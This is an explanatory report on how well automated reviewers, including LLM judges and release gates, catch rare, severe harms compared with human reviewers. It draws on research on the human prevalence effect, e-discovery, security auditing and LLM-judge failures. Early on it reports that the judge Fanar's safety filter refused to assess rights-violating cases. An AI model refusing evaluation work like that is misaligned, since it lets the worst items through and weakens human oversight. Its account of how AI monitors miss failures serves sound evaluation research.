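# Whether automated review catches the rare, severe harms that human reviewers would find

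## What is automated review, and why are rare, severe harms hard for it?

Automated review is the use of software to decide which of a large number of items need attention. The items can be posts on a social network, answers from a chatbot, X-ray images, legal documents or changes to a program. Almost all are harmless, but a few would do serious damage if missed, such as a threat that someone means to carry out or an X-ray showing a collapsed lung that no doctor has yet treated. Software can classify almost every item correctly and still miss most of those few, and the scores that developers usually publish do little to reveal this.

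An automated reviewer is any software that passes or flags items without a person looking first. It takes in an item, sometimes with context such as the earlier messages of a conversation or a written policy. The verdict often depends on whether a numerical score crosses a threshold that somebody chose.

The simplest automated reviewers apply rules that experts write by hand. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) discusses one used in monitoring medicines for side effects, where rules pick out the reports that concern a pregnancy. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation model, which estimates the probability that a piece of text belongs to each of eight categories,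 including violence and self-harm. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to assess another system's output or actions. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines one that reads transcripts of conversations between customers and an automated ordering agent. It gives a pass or fail, with a written reason, on each of three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. It sometimes also notes a suspected bug.

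An automated reviewer sometimes gives no verdict. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of language models on human rights, used the model Fanar as one of its judges. Fanar's safety filter stopped it from assessing rights-violating cases far more often than other cases. If a company's system treats a missing verdict as a pass, the worst items get through because their severity triggers the filter.

### Three jobs

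Some automated reviews take effect without a person checking the result. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had a rule-based release gate in addition to its language-model judge, and no person reviewed the gate's verdict before release. The gate failed a test conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check.

Others perform triage, in which software chooses what people look at and people decide what to do. Either step can fail. When a blogger livestreamed himself self-harming on TikTok, the company's software flagged the video within minutes, according to a spokesperson cited in LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*. The moderator who received it got an error message when trying to remove it, and the stream stayed up for around 15 minutes. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*,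 Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose sending an item to a person when several LLM judges disagree about it.

Software can also check items that people have already reviewed. This stretches the definition of automated review a little, but the software still produces its own result. Markov and colleagues checked their training data this way. They split the human-labelled examples in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged the examples where model and label disagreed, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, people relabelled all the flagged examples.

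A miss is a severe case that the reviewer did not flag, and the harm it does depends on how the software is used. When software decides alone, a miss is final. A miss in triage is nearly final, because nobody has a reason to open an item that the software passed. When software checks items that people have already reviewed, a miss does harm only if the person missed the case too.

### One million items

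Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are severe cases. Its automated reviewer flags 80 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, which makes 9,999 false alarms. People who open the 10,079 flagged items find 80 severe cases. The other 989,921 items form the unflagged pool, which contains the 20 missed cases.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
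| Prevalence | share of all items that are severe cases | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | share of severe cases that the reviewer flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Miss rate | one minus recall | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| False alarm rate (one minus specificity) | share of harmless items that the reviewer flags | 9,999 of 999,900, or 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are severe cases | 80 of 10,079, or about 0.8% |
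| Accuracy | share of all items that the reviewer gets right | 989,981 of 1,000,000, or about 99.0% |

The numbers are invented, but the prevalence is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) initially estimates that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that such estimates may change substantially. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

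At rates like these, low precision is hard to avoid. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half the flags in the million-item example to be real, with recall still at 80%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%. The reviewer can still be useful at low precision, because severe cases are about 79 times more common among the flagged items than in the full stream. A team that has time to open 126 items for each severe case it finds may be satisfied with that.

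None of these measures takes severity into account, meaning how much harm an item would do if it passed, so each of the 100 severe cases counts the same. Developers can build some severity into their categories, as Markov and colleagues did when they separated calls for violence against a group from derogatory stereotypes about it. But Clegg and colleagues argue that errors of the same type can differ in severity with their context. One of their examples is bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for years. If a patient is about to have a general anaesthetic, a summary of their record that leaves out an old course of bleomycin could contribute to their death, while leaving out some other old prescription might not matter.

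### Why high scores hide misses

A reviewer that flags nothing is wrong about only the 100 severe cases in a million items, so its accuracy is 99.99%. The reviewer that found 80 of those cases has a lower accuracy, 99.0%, because accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as one error each, and its 9,999 false alarms far outnumber the 80 cases it caught.

When violations are rare, accuracy can favour the reviewer that misses more of them. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, compares two judges on 1,000 examples, of which 83 were violations. One judge had a recall of 0.76 and missed 20 violations; the other had a recall of 0.57 and missed 36. The second judge still had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because it raised fewer false alarms. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on high-school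 programming exercises. The models typically recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time while passing three-quarters of the bad items. Bad programming feedback is neither severe nor especially rare. If only 0.01% of items were bad, missing three-quarters of them would lower the judge's accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

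Agreement with people has the same flaw. If a human reviewer labelled all million items perfectly, the reviewer that flags nothing would agree with that person 99.99% of the time. Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited their own human labellers. Harmless examples were so abundant that the agreement rate between labeller and auditor could be arbitrarily high. They stopped auditing at random and instead drew twenty examples for each category, ten that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated as probably undesired.

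Statisticians have a standard correction for agreement by luck, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is zero for the reviewer that flags nothing, as it should be. But it is only about 0.016 for the reviewer with 80% recall, which makes that reviewer also look little better than chance. Collot and colleagues warn that kappa collapses in this way when one class is rare.

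An agreement score also does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. The judges in *UDHRBench* matched human labels fairly consistently overall, but Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by roughly fourteen to one under one prompt and twenty to one under another. ChatGPT's errors were more often false alarms.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. On the million items, the working reviewer scores 0.895, clearly above the 0.5 for the one that flags nothing. But balanced accuracy weighs the two rates equally. A reviewer with 99% recall and a 20% false alarm rate also scores 0.895, though it would miss one severe case instead of 20 and raise almost 200,000 false alarms. Which reviewer is better depends on how bad a severe case is and how many people are available to check flagged items. Collot and colleagues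 want a single number because two can leave it unclear which judge is better. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. For rare, severe harms, reporting both rates seems safer.

### Why the rare case is also the unfamiliar one

So far we have taken the reviewer's recall as given. We have reason to expect it to be lower for rare cases than for common ones, and harder to check.

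The most obvious difficulty with rare harms is testing whether a reviewer catches them. A random sample of 10,000 items from the example contains one severe case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A sample of that size is too small to distinguish a recall of 80% from zero. Norén and colleagues describe how test sets overstate a reviewer's performance when their makers use an unrealistic mix of positive and negative cases or leave out the difficult positives.

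The same shortage affects training. Markov and colleagues used a method designed to find undesired examples, and after several rounds some subcategories still had very few. Ordinary training also aims for the best average performance, which rare cases barely affect. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) shows mathematically that, for a simple class of models, there are data sets on which ordinary training reaches accuracy only of order $\alpha$ on the worst-served subclass, where $\alpha$ is the rare subclass's share of the data. A training method that optimizes for the worst-served group reaches $1 - O(\alpha)$ on the same data, but it needs labels for the subclasses, so somebody must already know that the rare kind exists.

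Often nobody has labelled the rare, severe cases as a separate group. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Overall, it had a 0.87 chance of ranking a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without, where guessing would score 0.5. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The model scored 0.94 on those cases and only 0.77 on the untreated ones, which can kill. The model is old and current ones may well do better, but an average over a mixed group can hide a weak spot in any model. In the million-item example, the reviewer could have a recall of 80% and still find none of the ten strangest severe cases.

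Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that human experts work hard to learn the rare, dangerous and subtle variants of a disease. Much of the case for human review rests on that training, but a tired radiologist may still miss these variants.

Some severe cases are also hard for anyone to detect. OpenAI notes that the signs of risk in a conversation can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. A reviewer that scores one message at a time is unlikely to catch them. Omissions are even harder to detect because, according to Clegg and colleagues, they can currently be found only by checking a model's output against the source by hand.

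### The dispute, and the comparisons that could settle it

The first reason to automate review is the volume of content. Users post more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Investor.bg's *AI заменя онлайн модераторите, но не е по-добър от тях*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg report. No company could hire enough people to watch them all, and the work can do lasting emotional harm to those who do it. Software can process every item within moments and apply one standard throughout. If human reviewers have time for only a tenth of the content, they will miss most of the severe cases even if they make no mistakes.

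Critics fear that software misses unusual cases that a person would notice. In the Bloomberg report, 13 professional moderators say that AI is replacing workers faster than it can learn the job. Lynda Ouazar, a TikTok moderator until 2025, told LBC that the software could not tell someone holding a knife to commit a crime from someone holding one to cook. Software that overlooks one kind of case will overlook it every time, whereas human reviewers have different blind spots. The moderators have seen the failures first-hand, but their jobs are at stake, and a list of failures without a denominator gives no miss rate. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations, but those figures are averages over violations of every severity, so they don't show how well the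 models catch the rare, severe ones.

Much of the argument about automated review confuses three comparisons that need different evidence. One compares the machine with a human reviewer on the same items, with the same information. If the human's verdicts are used as the answer key, the machine can at best tie, and a case that both miss is counted as agreement.

Comparing the automated reviewer with the truth avoids that problem, if the truth is available. In practice, researchers use a reference standard, a judgement they treat as true, which usually comes from human experts with more time or information than an ordinary reviewer. Experts also disagree; the clinicians who rated chatbot responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Researchers must also apply the standard to the items that weren't flagged. In the example, those contain one severe case in about 49,500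 items, so researchers need special methods to estimate the misses without reading everything.

Whether a machine and a person together find more severe cases than either would alone depends heavily on how the work is arranged. Suppose a person who read all million items would find 70 of the 100 severe cases, and suppose that the person and the machine miss cases independently of each other. If both review everything and a flag from either is enough, they find 94. If the machine sorts first and the person sees only what it flags, they find 56, fewer than either would alone. The figure of 94 relies on a generous assumption of independence, because people may miss the same cases as software. If the person missed every case the machine missed, the total would drop to 80. The figure of 56 may be too low, since a person with 10,079 items to read can give each one more care than a person with a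 million.

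## How often do human reviewers miss rare, severe failures?

The reviewer in the last example, who reads a million items and finds 70 of the 100 severe cases, is invented, but a 30% miss rate is realistic. Experienced radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers slipped into their ordinary work. When colleagues from the same group read the same images in a test where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect: people get worse at finding things when they are rare. It is a good reason to doubt that human reviewers would have caught whatever the software missed.

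### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in a laboratory experiment that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers with no training in screening looked for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, which roughly imitated luggage in an X-ray machine. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did, although they could look at each image for as long as they liked.

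Experiments like this need many images, since at a prevalence of 1%, 2,000 images contain only 20 targets. No radiologist has time to read thousands of mammograms for a study. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, avoided this problem by adding test cases to the daily work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They chose 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. They gave the images fictitious names and histories and added them to the queue over nine months, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each case, and none reported noticing anything odd. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

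In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable. Misses were more common in the clinic than in the laboratory, but false alarms were less common, at 20% compared with 27%. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, though Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when they think the patient is real. That addresses the worry about effort, but some of the gap may come from the consequences of a false alarm, which sends a healthy woman for more tests in the clinic but affects no patient in the laboratory. It is hard to imagine a cleaner experiment, because radiologists would notice at once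 if half their patients had cancer.

The 30% figure comes from a study of cancers that Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes as fairly subtle, so it isn't an estimate for cancers in general. Some of them came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal. Estimates of the miss rate in ordinary breast screening range from 20% to 30%, and Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might account for perhaps half of those misses.

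*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that new US airport screeners also detected a smaller share of threats when threats were rare. Wolfe reports a similar effect among specialists who read cervical cancer tests.

People can also be good at finding a class of threats overall and still miss the rarest ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, and the study was not a controlled trial. But the pattern resembles the one that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in software, where a good average hid poor performance on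 some cases. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself.

| Who searched, and for what | Missed when rare | Missed when common |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained volunteers, tools (Wolfe and colleagues) | about 30% (in 1% of images) | about 7% (in 50%) |
| Radiologists, breast cancers (Evans and colleagues) | 30% (in about 1%) | 12% (in 50%) |
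| Game players, illegal items (Association for Psychological Science) | 73% (in under 0.15%) | 8% (in over 1%) |

### Why it happens, and what helps

Two changes in behaviour seem to explain most of the effect. People stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything, and they demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. Psychologists describe the second change with signal detection theory. In that theory each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence, and the viewer flags the image if the evidence exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses, even if the viewer's ability to tell targets from harmless items stays the same. The usual measure of that ability is

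$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. In the mammogram study's laboratory session, recall was 0.88 and the false alarm rate 0.27, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.8. Suppose that the radiologists in the clinic had the same $d'$ and had merely become strict enough to lower their false alarm rate to 20%. They would then have missed about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. Shorter searches could account for the rest. So could chance, because the clinic's false alarm rate comes from only 50 harmless mammograms, each read once.

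Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people miss rare targets because they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct themselves. In harder searches, such as X-rays of luggage, the tendency to miss rare targets has been harder to reduce. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses to lapses of attention, after testing 60 people at target prevalences of 10% and 50%. If that is also true of professionals, shorter shifts might help more than instructions to look carefully.

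Most attempts to help people catch rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe's group tried, including making two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. In that one, people did bursts of trials in which targets were common and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

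*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews later failed attempts to reduce the effect. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this made no difference. Asking people to pick out whatever most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it also meant that every image produced a flag. When researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

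Becker and colleagues had more success with seeded cases. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in blocks of 250 images, where 10% of the images contained a T. In one version they added 50 images, each with a T, and pointed out the T after the student had answered. The students then found more of the real targets, and their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the seeded cases. Eye tracking suggested that the students' eyes went more readily to things that looked like the seeded targets, and that the students did not inspect more items or lower their threshold.

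Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. It is less clear whether this would improve on current practice in medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not increase sensitivity beyond what a second reader achieves. The method can also only help with harms that somebody already knows how to imitate.

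The prevalence effect matters a lot when people compare human reviewers with software, because a test in which half the cases are positive overstates how well people catch rare ones. A classifier that scores each item separately against a fixed threshold is no more likely to miss a harmful item after a thousand harmless ones. If it missed 20% of the cancers in the mammogram study, it would look worse than the radiologists in the laboratory, who missed 12%, but better than the radiologists in the clinic, who missed 30%.

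Triage may not solve the problem either. In the million-item example, about 0.8% of the flagged items are severe, which is slightly lower than the rate of cancer in the clinic during the study.

All these experiments used images, so the numbers may not carry over to someone who reads chatbot transcripts. Psychologists have found the opposite effect in some tasks where people judge one item at a time. As bad examples become rarer, people start to count milder ones as bad. A moderator might therefore miss more harmful cases or flag more mild ones. The safest way to find out is to add known cases to the moderator's real queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

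### When experts disagree

Researchers have to ask clinicians whether a chatbot gave the wrong reply to someone who may be suicidal, and clinicians often disagree. No test can prove that the reply was wrong, whereas a biopsy can prove that a radiologist missed a cancer.

OpenAI describes the 71% to 77% agreement among its clinicians as fair reliability. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many replies the clinicians called undesirable. If each clinician called half the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

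Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreement more closely in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users with mental-health problems, varying the severity of the problem and how directly the user described it. Four language models answered each prompt, and three psychiatrists, following the same instructions, rated all 360 answers on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

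The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, and least about attention-deficit disorder. Some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews showed that one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the user engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the ratings produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement, and that hiring more raters would not fix this.

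Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree, and the researchers present their result only as proof that such disagreement can happen. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports much better agreement on a similar subject in its study of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Reliability among the clinicians was about 0.77, and a language-model judge reached 0.81 against their consensus.

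The form of the questions may explain part of the difference. VERA-MH's questions cover fairly specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot guides the user to human help, while the three psychiatrists scored the safety and quality of an answer. Raters can agree more easily on whether a chatbot mentioned a crisis line than on how well it did so. But high overall agreement can hide disagreement about the worst cases. Only three ratings of whether the chatbot kept within its proper role indicated high potential for harm, two of them because it shared information about suicide methods. That is far too few to show whether clinicians, or a judge, would reliably recognise such a failure.

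When severe cases are rare, even small errors by experts can make a reference standard unreliable. Suppose an expert labels every item in the million-item example, recognises 80 of the 100 severe cases, and wrongly labels only one in every 10,000 harmless items as severe. The expert's list of severe cases then contains 180 items, 100 of which are harmless. A machine that made no mistakes would flag only 80 of those 180, so its measured recall would be 44%, lower than that of a machine that had learned to copy the expert's mistakes.

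Researchers can reduce such errors by asking several experts to check every item on the list. This works for careless mistakes, but less well when the experts disagree about what is dangerous. If two psychiatrists find a reply acceptable and a third finds it dangerous, a majority vote removes it from the list of severe cases, even though it may be the kind of reply the developer should worry about.

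### Legal document review

Lawyers have compared human and automated review for decades, because the parties to a lawsuit may have to search huge collections for relevant documents. A relevant document can be rare, and overlooking one can decide the lawsuit, though it isn't usually a severe case in the sense used here.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied document searches for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit with about 40,000 documents. The lawyers described what they needed, and paralegals searched for it by keyword. The paralegals kept revising the searches until the lawyers believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had only about 20%.

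Blair and Maron measured recall by sampling documents that the searches had not returned and asking the lawyers to judge their relevance. They sampled mainly where they expected to find relevant documents, so the true recall may have been even lower. Much of the trouble came from vocabulary, because witnesses might call an accident an "incident", a "situation" or a "problem", and a search for "accident" found none of these.

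The misses came from keyword searches that people had designed. Nobody read all 40,000 documents, so this result is not evidence that human review is bad, though people sometimes cite it that way. It does show how wrong people can be about what share of the relevant documents they have found. About 79% of the documents the searches returned were relevant, so the lawyers had little reason to suspect that they were missing so many others.

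*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) makes a more direct comparison. In technology-assisted review, people judge some of the documents, and software sorts the rest using those judgements or rules that people write. The paper used results from a 2009 competition on emails from Enron, the failed energy company. For five topics, it compared technology-assisted teams with law students and professional reviewers who had read samples of the documents. Average recall, the share of relevant documents found, was 76.7% for the technology-assisted teams and 59.3% for the manual reviewers. Average precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, was 84.7% for the technology-assisted teams and 31.7% for the manual reviewers.

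The difference in recall was less consistent than the averages suggest. Manual reviewers found a larger share of the relevant documents on two of the five topics, and most of the overall gap came from two other topics on which they did very badly. The software's advantage in precision was much more consistent. For readers concerned mainly with misses, the study is weaker evidence for software than its title suggests.

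Critics have other objections. Grossman and Cormack picked teams that had done well, and Cormack had worked on one of them. Unlike the manual reviewers, the teams could also ask a senior lawyer what counted as relevant and appeal against judgements they thought wrong. On the other hand, the competition favoured the manual reviewers by treating their judgements as correct whenever nobody appealed. William Webber reanalysed the data and found that individual reviewers varied widely in reliability. A well-chosen and well-supervised group might have done much better.

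The study suggests that carefully run technology-assisted review can match ordinary manual review at finding relevant documents, with far less reading. The winning systems depended on skilled people, so the study provides little evidence about software that works alone.

### Software security

A security flaw can remain in a widely used program for decades while programmers read and change the code around it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. Automated tests had run the line of code containing that flaw five million times.

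These discoveries show that both people and older software missed serious flaws. They don't measure the model's recall, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed in the same programs. They don't measure people's recall either, because they exclude the many other flaws that security researchers have found and fixed in that code.

Recall is easier to measure when the flaws have been planted, because the total is known. DARPA, the US defence research agency, planted flaws for its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 different planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws, but recall can't be calculated for those because nobody knows how many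 the code contained. The 54 is the combined total for all seven systems, so no single system had that recall. No human team searched the same code, so the contest can't show whether people would have done better.

Another approach is to test a tool on flaws that people have already found. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested CREED this way. CREED asks a language model what the programmer assumed when writing a piece of code and when that assumption might fail. One of their examples is a login function that returns the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, so that an attacker can't learn who has an account. But the function does extra work when the user exists, so an attacker could still learn this by timing the reply.

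CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recently published flaws, a recall of 78%, ten percentage points higher than the best competing tool's. Liu and Böhme counted a flaw as found only if the explanation matched the published description and the repair. This is stricter than checking whether the tool flagged the right function, since a tool can do that for the wrong reason.

Somebody had eventually noticed all 50 flaws, so the test can't measure recall on flaws that everybody still misses. CREED also had an easier job than a human auditor, because Liu and Böhme gave it functions they already knew were vulnerable. It produced 7.9 reports for every known flaw it found, or about six for each function in the test. At that rate, it would produce about 60,000 reports on a program with 10,000 functions. Some would describe real flaws that nobody had noticed, but a person would have to read the reports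 to find out which, and serious flaws would be rare among them.

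## What do language-model judges miss when people check the same AI outputs?

Language-model judges are fairly good at flagging false statements in another AI system's output. They are much worse at catching important omissions and bad conclusions reached through reasoning that reads well. Researchers learned this by having people check outputs that a judge had also assessed. They also found a product whose judge recorded many possible problems, but whose release gate never used those records.

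### A judge that the release gate ignored

Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. It searches a menu, fills a cart and answers questions, and it should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The researchers tested the version for a Singapore coffee brand, using software to generate conversations with five to nine customer messages each, in English or Mandarin.

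An analyst then read the full transcripts, including the commands the agent sent to the menu and the cart. In one batch, the analyst found nine faults that recurred across conversations, and the automated checks had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations that had all passed the release gate, the analyst confirmed 23 separate defects.

The two results probably measure different things. The first batch runs from conversation 166 to 196 and the second from 166 to 265, so the first seems to be part of the second. The paper credits the gate with the two catches, but the gate passed every conversation in the larger batch. The catches more likely come from a log of the judge's failing scores. If so, 2 out of 9 is the judge's catch rate and 0 out of 23 is the gate's. Because the gate doesn't use the judge's scores, the second result would have been 0 out of 23 even with a perfect judge.

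Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the misses. One is that the judge assesses a single reply, but the fault often lies in how that reply relates to earlier messages. In one test, the customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the allergy against the dairy items in the cart. A judge that looks only at the last reply can't tell whether the agent did this.

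The judge also misses many defects because its scoring sheet doesn't cover them. It can fail the agent only on intent, brand tone and personalisation. Half of the 30 patterns the researchers confirmed across all their batches concerned something else, such as losing track of the cart, mishandling a confirmation or overlooking an allergen.

The last reason is that the judge and the gate are not connected. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand tone. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

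The missing connection is the best supported of the three because the evidence comes from the program's code and logs, not from anyone's opinion of a transcript. The evidence about single replies is weaker. The paper ranks defects by how likely the judge is to catch them, from "medium" down to almost never, but gives no counts, and the 114 notes suggest the judge could describe problems that span several messages.

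Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its observations. That may overrate the judge, because they did not check each note against a human reading of the same conversation. In a separate exercise, two annotators read 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One marked 15 as defective and the other 9, with 8 in common, so together they marked 16, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. If the 80 were typical, roughly two-thirds or more of the notes were on conversations in which neither annotator would have found anything wrong. A gate that failed every conversation with a note might therefore block many good ones.

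The annotators missed defects too. Seven of their eight disagreements were over real defects that one of them had overlooked, so one annotator missed six or seven of about 15. A single analyst found the 23 defects in the larger batch, so the true number may be higher.

The researchers propose showing the judge how the cart and the open order change from message to message, adding the missing categories, and letting a low score fail the gate. They haven't tested these changes. They predict that adding categories alone would correct the labels on defects the judge already flags but uncover few new defects.

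All of this comes from company researchers studying one product and one judge, and the counts are small. The test also included an unusually large share of the complicated conversations that the gate handles worst, so the gate might do better with ordinary customers. The researchers rated most of the problems they confirmed in a third batch as serious, such as mistakes with money or confirming an order. But only 2 of the 30 patterns fell under safety, which includes overlooked allergens. The study is most useful as a warning against estimating a judge's recall from what a company's release process blocked, since the two can be unrelated.

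### Bad reasoning that reads well

Connecting the judge to the gate would not help if the judge approved the bad outputs. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested how often judges approve bad medical diagnoses. They wrote five versions of each of 40 rare-disease cases, removing more of the important clues each time. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed every version and explained their reasoning. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven aspects, including the diagnosis, the alternatives considered and the clarity of the writing.

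The researchers collected 142 failures, which the panel had scored at 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. They then asked four language models to score the same outputs with the same instructions. They also gave each model the correct diagnosis, which a reviewer in ordinary use wouldn't have. A score of at least 0.75 counted as approval.

| Judge | Failures approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 48% |
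| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 | 89% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100% |

If anything, these numbers understate the judges' errors, because a score of 0.5 for a clear failure did not count as an approval. In one case, the patient had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the model diagnosed one further down, in the first part of the small intestine. The panel gave the diagnosis zero, while automated judges gave it full marks even though they had been given the correct answer.

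GPT-4o-mini's total of 48% combines two very different results. It approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but 97% of the answers that had failed for their reasoning about alternative diagnoses. It had been given the correct diagnosis to compare against, but it had no answer key for the reasoning and had to assess whether a plausible argument was sound. Reviewers looking for rare, severe harms usually have no answer key either.

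The DeepSeek model was the strictest of the four judges on reasoning, approving a third of the outputs that the panel had failed for poor reasoning, but it approved every output that the panel had failed for poor communication. Combining two judges with different weaknesses could catch more failures, though the researchers didn't test this.

Ajmal M. and colleagues gave the judges only failures, so the experiment can't measure a false alarm rate. A judge that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Two of the judges also graded some of their own answers, and both scored those answers higher than the other judges did. Above all, the judges are weak by current standards. Three are small models with about 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is old and cheap. A current frontier model would probably approve fewer of these failures, but this experiment can't show how many fewer.

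### Omissions

An omission leaves a judge even less to examine than a bad argument does. Clegg and colleagues warned that a summary of a patient's record could leave out the one old prescription that matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge catches such omissions in the kind of notes that AI scribes produce. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the written record. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

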